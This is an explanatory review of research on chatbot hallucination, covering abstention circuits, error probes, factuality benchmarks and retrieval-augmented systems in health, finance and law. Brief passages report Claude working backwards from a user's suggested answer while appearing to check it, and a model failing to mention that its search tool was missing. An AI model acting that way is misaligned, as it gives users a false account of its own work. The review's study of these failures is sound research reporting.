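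The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, and it distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.81. But it was zero or above for 27% of unanswerable questions, from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. In those cases the models favoured answering, even though their activations generally carried information about whether a question was answerable.

To find the parts of the network responsible, the team attached adjustable gates to selected components. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They did this twice, once while pushing all the gates open and once while pushing them all shut. The components whose gates resisted this pressure form the commit-abstain circuit, typically about 5% of a model's components. Those classed as promoting an answer tended to act in earlier layers than those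 classed as promoting abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the push towards abstention often comes too late and is too weak to overcome the push towards answering.

The measure behind the 27% records whether a model answers, not whether its statement is false, so the figure is not a hallucination rate. In one example, Ministral 3B was given a text saying that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats in a Scottish election, and was asked "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" The model replied that Labour's key figures did not return. The study counts this as a failure to abstain, although the reply corrects a false premise. The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about the paracetamol limit.

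### Strengthening the push towards abstention

Nguyen and colleagues then multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components. The table shows each model's false-answer rate, meaning the share of unanswerable questions that it still favoured answering. The starting average is slightly above 27% because this experiment used only the half of the questions set aside for testing.

| Model | Normal strength | 3 times | 100 times |
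|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 22.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.4% | 17.9% | 22.4% |
| Ministral 3B | 25.2% | 18.9% | 23.1% |
| Ministral 14B | 38.0% | 24.5% | 38.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 35.1% | 14.4% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 | 19.5% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
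| Average | 29.6% | 19.7% | 26.5% |

At three times normal strength, the intervention cut the average false-answer rate by about a third, but false abstentions, in which a model declines an answerable question, rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Because the test contained equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the share of wrong decisions stayed at about 31%. The intervention made the models decline more questions but hardly improved their ability to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

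At 100 times normal strength, eight of the ten models lost most or all of the reduction, while both Gemma models continued to improve. The researchers attribute the reversal to normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size between layers. If R is the activity already in the network, h is the output of a boosted component and α is the multiplier, the next layer receives R + αh after rescaling. R still matters when α is 3, but when αh is much larger than R, rescaling cancels out α and leaves almost nothing of R, including what the earlier layers had extracted from the question. The next layer then responds mainly to h, which was not enough by itself to make most models abstain.

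This explains why results at 100 and 1,000 times were nearly identical. The measure may also partly explain the return to the starting rate. It counts any first token outside the list of 17 as an answer, so if extreme scaling made the model produce nonsense, the model would still appear to be answering.

The components' roles also varied between models. On average, removing the abstention-promoting components made models switch from abstaining to answering on more questions than the reverse. In four of the ten models, however, more questions switched to abstention. In Ministral 14B, 17.5% of questions switched to abstention and 2.9% to answering.

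Steering can also affect how often a larger model abstains. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) identified a pattern of activity in Gemma 4 31B that is linked to the confidence the model expresses in words. Shifting this pattern towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. However, the paper reports that stated confidence is a better guide to whether the model will stand by an answer than to whether the answer is right.

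### Detecting errors without steering

A developer can also leave the model's activity unchanged and use it as a warning. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on how much each component of the circuit contributed to the margin. Compared with using the sign of the margin, the classifier raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. These figures imply that false answers fell much less, from 29.6% to about 24.5%, so most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions.

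The classifier was right for 92% of the open questions but only about 75% to 77% of those with supplied documents. One open question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, while the classifier favoured abstention because the question is an unsolved research problem. Questions about unsolved problems often sound different from ordinary factual questions, so the classifier's success may partly reflect the type of question rather than what the model lacks.

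Unsupported statements can sometimes be detected without examining the model that wrote them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected them from the activations of a second model that read the text, so the detector can't be relying on the first model's knowledge of its own limits. The evidence comes largely from one English benchmark, and the paper makes no claim about medicine, law or finance.

Detectors also transfer poorly between topics. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general knowledge, law, finance, school science, moral judgement and computer code. For each topic, they trained a detector to predict errors from a small set of neurons, the network's individual processing units. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the topic used for training but 0.563 on the others, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. A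 detector trained on general knowledge reached 0.617 on finance and 0.604 on school science.

The researchers conclude that different topics involve different error-related neurons. The differences could also come from the test formats, since the tasks varied by topic. In the finance test, for instance, models labelled the sentiment of financial phrases, which is a very different task from advising a saver about a pension. Detectors transferred best between law and science, which both had multiple-choice tests.

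Vaddi and Vaddi also tried to change the error rate by switching these neurons off or scaling them up to three times normal strength. Across the three models they tested, the average error rate changed by less than one percentage point. So changing activity that predicts errors does not necessarily prevent them.

### Signals that change during a conversation

Most of these experiments used single questions. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe that separates true from false answers stays reliable as a conversation continues. The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and added ready-made conversations to its input as if it had taken part in them. In one, the assistant made increasingly strange claims about chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy in the body.

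After that conversation, the probe rated false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, but on general factual questions it fell only from 99% to 95%. In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the ratings flipped depending on which side the model was playing. Steering the model in the same direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

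Lampinen and colleagues found that an internal check can fail on the subject under discussion while still working on unrelated facts. They studied only a few conversations, several deliberately extreme, so the results do not show how often this happens when someone discusses symptoms or savings. The role a chatbot plays can also affect such signals. An August 2025 post on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes how Claude's "I don't know" features became more active when it played a young child, although it could normally answer the question. This could matter for a tutoring chatbot that plays a fellow pupil.

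### Repairing a model from the inside

The results support a limited version of the idea that models have information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. For unanswerable questions, a classifier can extract more information from a model's activity than the model's first token reveals. But this signal misses many false answers, and what works in one model or topic may fail in another. The experiments also do not show why models tend so strongly to answer. Tests that reward guessing could have contributed during training, but Nguyen and colleagues did not examine that.

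Using a model's internal activity to trigger a search, a warning or an abstention looks like a more promising fix than strengthening the model's tendency to abstain. A developer would need to calibrate the trigger for each model and subject, using examples with known answers, and check that it did not block too many good replies. The developer would also need access to the model's activations, which a clinic or pension provider using a closed commercial chatbot generally lacks. Checks that use only a model's outputs do not need this access.

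None of these studies tested whether such repairs make health, financial or teaching advice more accurate, or whether the benefit lasts through a long conversation. Lindsey and colleagues did trace a few medical answers. Given a pregnant patient's symptoms, Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt never named the condition. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. This shows that researchers can sometimes inspect a model's medical reasoning, but the original answer was sensible, so the experiment did not test a way to prevent errors.

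Another of their examples resembles tutoring. A user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude could not calculate the cosine directly. It worked backwards from the user's answer while appearing to check it, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. The researchers could trace these steps through the network, but their method did not show why Claude used the suggested answer.

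## Benchmark tests of how often models state false things

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. It needs only a chatbot's replies, so outsiders can test closed commercial products. Keeping the questions hard enough is difficult. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5-thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, got 95.1% of SimpleQA right when it could search the web. SimpleQA's own answers have an estimated error rate of about 3%, so there is little room left for improvement. On LongFact, which asks for long answers about well-documented topics, GPT-5 models can keep hallucinated claims to about 1% of the total even without search.

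### How HalluHard marks a conversation

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, is deliberately harder. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on computer code. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from guidelines published before 2023, such as those from NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England. Experts reviewed the questions. One is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, including how they work and what they typically target. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, for three turns in all. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

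For everything except code, a language model extracts individual claims from each reply, and the testers sample five of them. An automated judge searches for evidence in up to five rounds and opens the full text of sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the judge finds either a reference failure or a content failure. An earlier method, SAFE, used only search-engine snippets, so it could miss support in a table or footnote. For code, the judge checks the whole reply for packages or functions that do not exist.

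Fan and colleagues tested the judge by comparing its verdicts with the labels that their two postgraduate checkers had agreed on. The judge matched these labels 97.0% of the time on whether a source was real and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The two postgraduates, working separately, had agreed with each other 93.5% and 92.5% of the time, respectively. About one in eight of the judge's verdicts on content is therefore open to dispute, and the comparison covered only research questions.

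The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that the team tested both with and without web search. The rates for code are shares of replies, and the others are shares of claims.

| Model | Average | Medical guidelines | Research papers | Legal cases | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
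| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by slightly less than a third for GPT-5.2-thinking. It helped most on medical guidelines and research papers, although nearly half of GPT-5.2-thinking's medical claims still failed. With search, GPT-5.2-thinking's rate rose slightly on legal cases, and Opus 4.5's rose slightly on code. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released several newer models, so these figures are better evidence of what search can and cannot fix than of how today's chatbots perform.

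Search prevented a larger share of reference failures than of content failures. On the research questions, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0% with search, and GPT-5.2-thinking's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. With search on, GPT-5.2-thinking had about eight content failures for every reference failure.

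Fan and colleagues suggest that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its details usually appear only in the full text. The models also could not open PDF files directly from links, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude cited more encyclopedias and similar pages, whereas GPT more often found the research papers. Opus 4.5's lower rate may therefore be partly due to choosing sources that are easier to open, as well as to more careful reading.

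### Model size, reasoning and later turns

Larger models generally hallucinated less. The average rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for the full GPT-5, all without reasoning or search. However, size made almost no difference on medical guidelines, where the same three models had rates of 95.3%, 92.7% and 92.8%. The newer GPT-5.2 had a lower medical rate of 72.7%.

Reasoning had mixed effects. Switching it on lowered GPT-5's average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%, but made no meaningful difference for DeepSeek's model. It also did not help GPT-5.2 on medical guidelines. The effect of increasing the amount of reasoning was even less predictable. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus 4.5's stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

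More reasoning also led both models to cite more sources, which gave them more chances to be wrong. HalluHard grades at most five claims per reply, so a patient who reads a longer reply in full may see more false claims even if the measured rate stays the same.

In the subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, which supports Fan and colleagues' view that models build on their own mistakes. But most did not recur, so repetition may not fully explain the rise. Follow-up questions may also concern more obscure details. In coding conversations, rates fell as users moved from a broad request to fixing a particular function, which left less room for invention.

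The team used a separate set of 350 short questions to see when models decline to answer. Some asked about artworks and research papers that the team had made up, and others about real but obscure ones, such as a work shown in a local gallery or a paper with fewer than 50 citations. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to answer wrongly about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that a real item usually leaves some trace in the training text, which encourages models to guess. This fits the finding that a familiar name can switch off Claude's refusal. The result also implies that asking about a real but rare disease may be riskier than asking about one that doesn't exist.

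### Why these rates overstate everyday error

A rate of 30% or 60% on HalluHard does not mean that a chatbot's ordinary answers are wrong that often. The questions focus on details that are rare in training text, and half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. Requiring chatbots to cite sources also creates additional errors. For example, HalluHard would record a hallucination if a chatbot gave the correct dose limit for paracetamol but cited a leaflet that does not mention the limit.

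In OpenAI's chart of four of its models, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims in ordinary use were incorrect. On HalluHard without search, the same model's average was 64.8%, about fourteen times as high. Web access explains part of the gap. But search only halved Opus 4.5's rate on HalluHard and helped GPT-5.2-thinking less, so most of the difference probably comes from HalluHard's harder questions and stricter marking.

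In the same chart, 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. GPT-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims per response and o3 made 7.7, so the lower error rate was not a result of saying much less. GPT-5-main, which answers without extended reasoning, made a major incorrect claim in 11.6% of responses and averaged 5.9 correct claims per response.

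An average over all ChatGPT traffic can still understate how often a particular user gets false answers. A saver who asks about her pension provider's own rules, for example, wants a detail that few documents contain. In that respect, her question is more like the ones in HalluHard than a typical question about a capital city or a recipe.

### The unusual denominator in AA-Omniscience

Unlike HalluHard, which does not reward a model for admitting ignorance, the AA-Omniscience benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis takes into account whether a model declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health, law and business. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, a language model generated the questions from academic and industry sources.

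The main result is a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. A question the model declines to answer scores zero. This is the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the deduction for a wrong answer set at one point.

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above zero. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and answers 79% of questions correctly. Models do about equally well on the firm's published and private questions, so there is little sign that training on the published ones inflates the scores.

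Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals. Claude Fable 5.2's scores imply that it got about 12 questions in 100 wrong, since 79 minus 12 is 67. That leaves 9 that it declined or got partly right, so its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. The table compares it with two invented models.

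| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Invented model that knows little and declines often | 10 | 7 | 83 | 8% | 3 |
| Invented model that always declines | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0 |

The measure is how often a model states a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. This is useful, but a weak model can still rank near the top. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

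The lowest rate, 4%, belongs to a version of Google's Gemini 4, so this version got at most 4 questions in 100 wrong, about a third of Claude Fable 5.2's total. Which model is better depends on how serious an error would be. Suppose a pharmacist wants answers only when they are at least 90% likely to be right, which corresponds to deducting 9 points for each wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2's results would then score about −29. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat that if it answered just over 5% of the questions correctly. Claude might decline more often if the question stated the stricter rule.

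### OpenAI's tests on its users' conversations

OpenAI tests new models on prompts taken from ChatGPT and publishes the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes three sets of prompts. "Factuality Heavy" represents conversations that depend on facts. "User Flagged Failures" contains conversations in which users reported that an earlier model had made a factual error. "High Stakes" consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. A language model with web access grades the replies and records the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one.

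GPT-5.6 Sol reduced error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model for free ChatGPT users, reduced them by more than 60% on the high-stakes prompts but only by about 30% on the others. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of high-stakes responses containing an error fell by 68% with Sol and 62% with Luna.

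These are relative reductions, so a 60% cut in the error rate could mean going from 10% to 4% or from 50% to 20%. The difference would matter to someone asking about a medicine. OpenAI warns that rates on these sets do not represent normal use, because it chose difficult prompts.

The flagged conversations also reflect the weaknesses of older models, so a new model with different weaknesses can look better on them than it really is. They include only errors that users noticed, which probably leaves out many of the most convincing ones. But GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about as much on the factuality-heavy set, which does not depend on user reports, so the way OpenAI selected the flagged prompts cannot explain the whole gain.

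OpenAI used the test on flagged conversations again in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The test checks whether the new model makes any factual error and whether it repeats the error the user reported. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna also improved on their predecessors. The gains were largest when the models had little time to reason.

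In a related test, OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a web search while the search tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Disclosure matters to users because an answer from memory looks much like one that follows a search.

Users do not always find later versions more reliable. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reported that developers complained of unstable behaviour and more hallucination after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, despite the model's strong official scores. These complaints are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but they concern tasks that OpenAI did not choose.

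A model can make fewer false statements but leave out more, and a hallucination rate alone does not measure the omissions. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI marks against criteria written by doctors, can detect them. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 on it after an adjustment for length, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it made fewer factual errors on the flagged conversations. Its answers were about 45% shorter, and OpenAI attributes the lower score to the details they no longer covered. However, GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than its predecessor on HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians' questions.

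### Medical training and step-by-step reasoning

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on medical text typically hallucinated more often on medical tasks than general-purpose models did. The team, which is not the Kim and colleagues who audited definitions of hallucination, tested seven general-purpose models and four medical ones on medical reasoning and information retrieval. The median share of answers without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general-purpose models and 51.3% for the medical ones.

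The result shows that a medical label does not guarantee accuracy. The medical models were generally much smaller than the general-purpose ones, so the result does not show that medical training makes a model worse. A fairer test would compare the same model before and after medical training. Whatever the cause, a clinic choosing between products may find that a strong general-purpose model hallucinates less than a specialised one.

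Kim, Jeong and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, which significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, the share of answers without a hallucination rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Doctors traced 64–72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than missing knowledge.

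Reasoning had a much clearer benefit here than on HalluHard, probably because the tasks differ. Working through a patient's history in order can expose a contradiction between two dates or symptoms in the prompt, but it can't supply the wording of a guideline that the model never learned. The two results suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps most when the model already has the information it needs.

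The team also surveyed about 70 clinicians. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 91.8% had encountered a medical hallucination and 84.7% thought that hallucinations could harm patients. The survey was small, and people who had seen such errors may have been more willing to take part. It shows that clinicians encounter these errors at work but doesn't measure how often.

### Warning the model about false details

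Another simple remedy is to tell the model to be careful. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this in a study of "adversarial hallucination attacks". They wrote 300 short clinical cases and planted one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease in each. Doctors checked the cases. Six models then responded to every case under three conditions: with normal settings, with a warning designed to reduce hallucination, and with the randomness in word choice turned off. This produced 5,400 replies. The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if the model accepted the invented detail and elaborated on it.

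With normal settings, the models did so in 66% of cases on average. The warning reduced this to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, improved from 53% to 23%. Turning off randomness made no significant difference. This is not surprising, because it makes a model give its most likely reply more consistently, even when that reply is wrong.

These models are now old, and their percentages should not be applied to current ones, but the size of the effect is still informative. A warning took almost no effort to add and removed about a third of the failures, but the average model still accepted an invented detail in more than 40% of cases.

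The experiment did not test how the warning affects answers when every detail is real. Each case contained an invented detail, so flagging more details as doubtful could only improve a model's result. In a real clinic, most unfamiliar test names belong to real tests. The warning might make a model flag those as well, much as strengthening the abstention components made models decline more answerable questions. A fuller test would mix invented details with real but rare ones, and count how often a model accepts an invented detail or flags a real one.

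### Right once and right every time

Most of these benchmarks score one reply to each question, but a chatbot answers the same question for many people, who word it differently. Google researchers Kelly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Humanity's First Exam*, published in November. They developed its 544 questions, which are easy for people, from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

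Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the same five averaged 86%. The researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide how poorly it can do.

Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. The exact figures therefore apply more to a patient who sends a photograph of a medicine label than to one who types a question. But models are also less likely to answer a text question correctly every time than once, partly because each extra attempt adds a chance of error. A model with a 97% chance of being right each time and independent errors would answer all five versions of a question correctly only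 about 86% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since models fail some questions repeatedly and others never. A pension provider that tries a question once and gets the right answer therefore cannot tell whether the model would get it wrong on other attempts.

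## Experiments that give the chatbot documents or web search

A chatbot that reads the right document before it answers depends less on what its model learned in training. In favourable conditions, this prevents most wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial retrieval products and a model without documents on 1,000 short factual questions. The model got about 56% wrong, while the products got 2–3% wrong.

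The researchers had collected one web page for each question, and 982 of the 1,000 pages contained the answer. They work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the three products. On HalluHard, where models had to find their own sources for harder questions, web search only halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate. Retrieval can go wrong at several points, and one question about bank fees illustrates most of them.

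### A question about a bank's fees

Suppose a customer with a Plus account asks her bank's chatbot what it will cost to withdraw £200 worth of euros from a cash machine in Spain. The bank's fee schedule sets a 3% fee for cash withdrawals abroad, which would be £6, but a note at the end exempts Plus customers' withdrawals in the euro area. According to the schedule, most machine operators don't charge a fee of their own. The correct answer is that the bank will charge her nothing, but the machine's operator might.

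Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the bank's documents into passages, often a few paragraphs long. The 3% fee and the exemption are at opposite ends of the schedule, so they end up in different passages. If the search finds only the passage with the fee, the chatbot will answer £6. That answer is faithful to the passage but wrong, because the exemption is missing.

When a user asks a question, the software searches the documents for passages that resemble it. A keyword search looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. An embedding search turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Many systems combine the two, but they may still find nothing relevant. For example, a customer might ask about the fee for withdrawing cash abroad, while the bank's fee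 schedule calls this a "non-sterling cash transaction". If the search misses that passage, the model may answer with a typical fee that it learned in training.

The software ranks the results, sometimes using a second model to reread them, and keeps the top few. The collection may still contain last year's schedule, which lists a fee of 2%. That schedule matches the question as well as the current schedule does, so the software can rank it first and the chatbot can then give an answer of £4.

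The software then inserts the chosen passages into the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer from them. The model may ignore a passage and give a fee learned in training, or it may overstate what the passage says, for instance by turning "most operators make no charge" into "there is nothing else to pay". Finally, the chatbot cites its source, but a link labelled "fee schedule" would look equally reassuring whether the answer gave the fee as £0, £4 or £6.

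How often the search fails depends on the documents and the questions. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) built a test from the online encyclopedia of the video game Minecraft. Their search returned five passages for each question, and for 91% of the answerable questions, these included the passage the question was based on. For the other 9%, the model might not have seen the fact it needed.

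### When the documents lack the answer

Eighteen of the questions that Do Rosario and colleagues used had no answer in the documents. The researchers asked each one three times, so a product that answers only from its documents should have declined to answer all 54 times.

| Product | Correct, all questions | Declined, all questions | Answered although the documents lacked the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
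| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 |

The Gemini product had the highest accuracy, but the OpenAI product came first when the researchers deducted four points for each wrong or unsupported answer. The Gemini product was right in 33 of its 53 unsupported answers because its model had already learned the facts. A model is much less likely to have learned one bank's fees, so unsupported answers about them would probably be false more often.

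*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, mostly from Google, 2024) gives a precise way to separate search failures from reading failures. It counts passages as sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because Paris could be the one in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer does not have to be true, so last year's fee schedule would count as sufficient.

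The models tested were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and others from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. All of them gave some wrong answers even when the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question, so better search alone could not have removed every error. When the passages were insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. But the strongest models still answered correctly in 35–62% of the cases with insufficient passages, partly from what they had learned in training, so a rule to decline in all such cases would also block many correct answers.

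Joren and colleagues found that models declined to answer fewer questions when given retrieved documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of declining fell from 100% to 18.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. They suggest that having any text to draw on makes a model more confident. Some of this drop was desirable, however, because the documents supplied many of the answers.

DeclineCraft tests how models respond when a search cannot supply the answer. Its 300 questions concern things added to the game after the document collection's cut-off date, so neither the documents nor, as far as the researchers could establish, the models' training data contained the answers. Across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, models admitted that they lacked the information on an average of 17.1% of these questions without retrieval and 56.4% with one search. On this evidence,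 retrieval makes models more likely to admit gaps in their information. Related passages can make a gap visible. For example, when asked about copper horse armour, Gemma 4 31B noted that the text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions.

Other models treated the missing item as if it did not exist. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so would give no protection, when it gives 4 points. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as failures because the model had no basis for them. A bank's chatbot could make the same mistake about an account the bank launched last week.

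When models could request up to two more rounds of search, the share of cases in which they admitted not knowing the answer fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, admitted after one search that it knew nothing about a creature called a Sulfur Cube, but after more searching it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment cannot show whether the extra text or the wording of the follow-up prompt caused the drop in admissions.

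The documents often cover only part of a question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested two small models on three-part questions about immigration, studying abroad and software. One question was whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires and whether a 70% average is enough. With no instruction on how to use the documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims on 71% of the parts the documents did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%.

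Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say when the material did not cover something, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. This is a large effect for a small change, but the test had only 30 cases, all written by one person. The effect also does not carry over to every product, since the Gemini product in the commercial comparison had an instruction to decline and still answered almost everything.

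### Text that models stretch or believe too readily

The same instruction was less effective against over-reading, where a model claims more than its source supports. One model was told that "most programmes require 6.5" in an English test and answered that the score needed is 6.5. An applicant with a lower score might give up on a course that would have accepted her. In another case, a model was told that "many job sites prohibit bots" and answered with an unqualified "no".

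The measured rate of such errors depends on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 found an added or strengthened claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge, found one in 17% and 19% of the same answers. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts and agreed with Haiku on 20 and Sonnet on 22. People and models can easily tell whether a chatbot has answered a question, but they often disagree about whether it has slightly overstated its source.

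Models rarely ignore a passage when it is the only one they are given. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 trivia questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. A bank's chatbot is therefore likely to repeat whichever schedule its search finds, even if it is last year's.

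Whether a model has already answered also affects how often it follows a false sentence. When the models gave their own answer before receiving the false sentence, Claude followed it 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. Both followed it less often on well-known facts. A chatbot that has already quoted a fee from memory may therefore be somewhat less likely to accept a correct fee schedule it retrieves later, although the experiment tested only false corrections.

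Fees may be a harder case than film directors because fees change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text influences models least on facts that are disputed or change over time. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect from how often editors had revised an item's entry in the Wikidata database, but those items were mostly stable facts about creative works.

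Telling a model to abstain helps little if the text it receives is false. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), small models received five passages, one of which contained the answer. In one condition, the researcher replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one. The models should have declined to answer, but they often did not. Only a model's own memory could reveal the change, and the usual instruction is to trust the passage over memory.

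### Eight systems that answer legal questions

The closest current measurement of complete systems comes from law. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) paired each of two search methods, keyword-based and embedding-based, with each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-5, Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 8x7B. The eight systems answered 149 English questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 French questions about a national civil code.

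Across systems, between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate on the civil code, at 8.3%, and tied for the lowest on the GDPR, at 20.1%. Only 1–2% of its claims were unsupported, because a faulty answer usually contained one unsupported claim among many supported ones. A reader who checked a few sentences of such an answer would probably miss the error.

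Changing the search method had large effects, raising some rates and lowering others. With embedding search, GPT-5's rates rose to 22.0% on the civil code and 36.2% on the GDPR. Llama's rate also rose on the GDPR but fell from 45.8% to 32.1% on the civil code. Developers therefore have to test the search method and the model together, on the documents they will use.

The lowest figure, 8.3% for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, may be too low. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate for the same setup, which is meant to count only contradicted claims and so should never exceed the main rate, but it is 16.6%. The two rates were evidently calculated from different labels.

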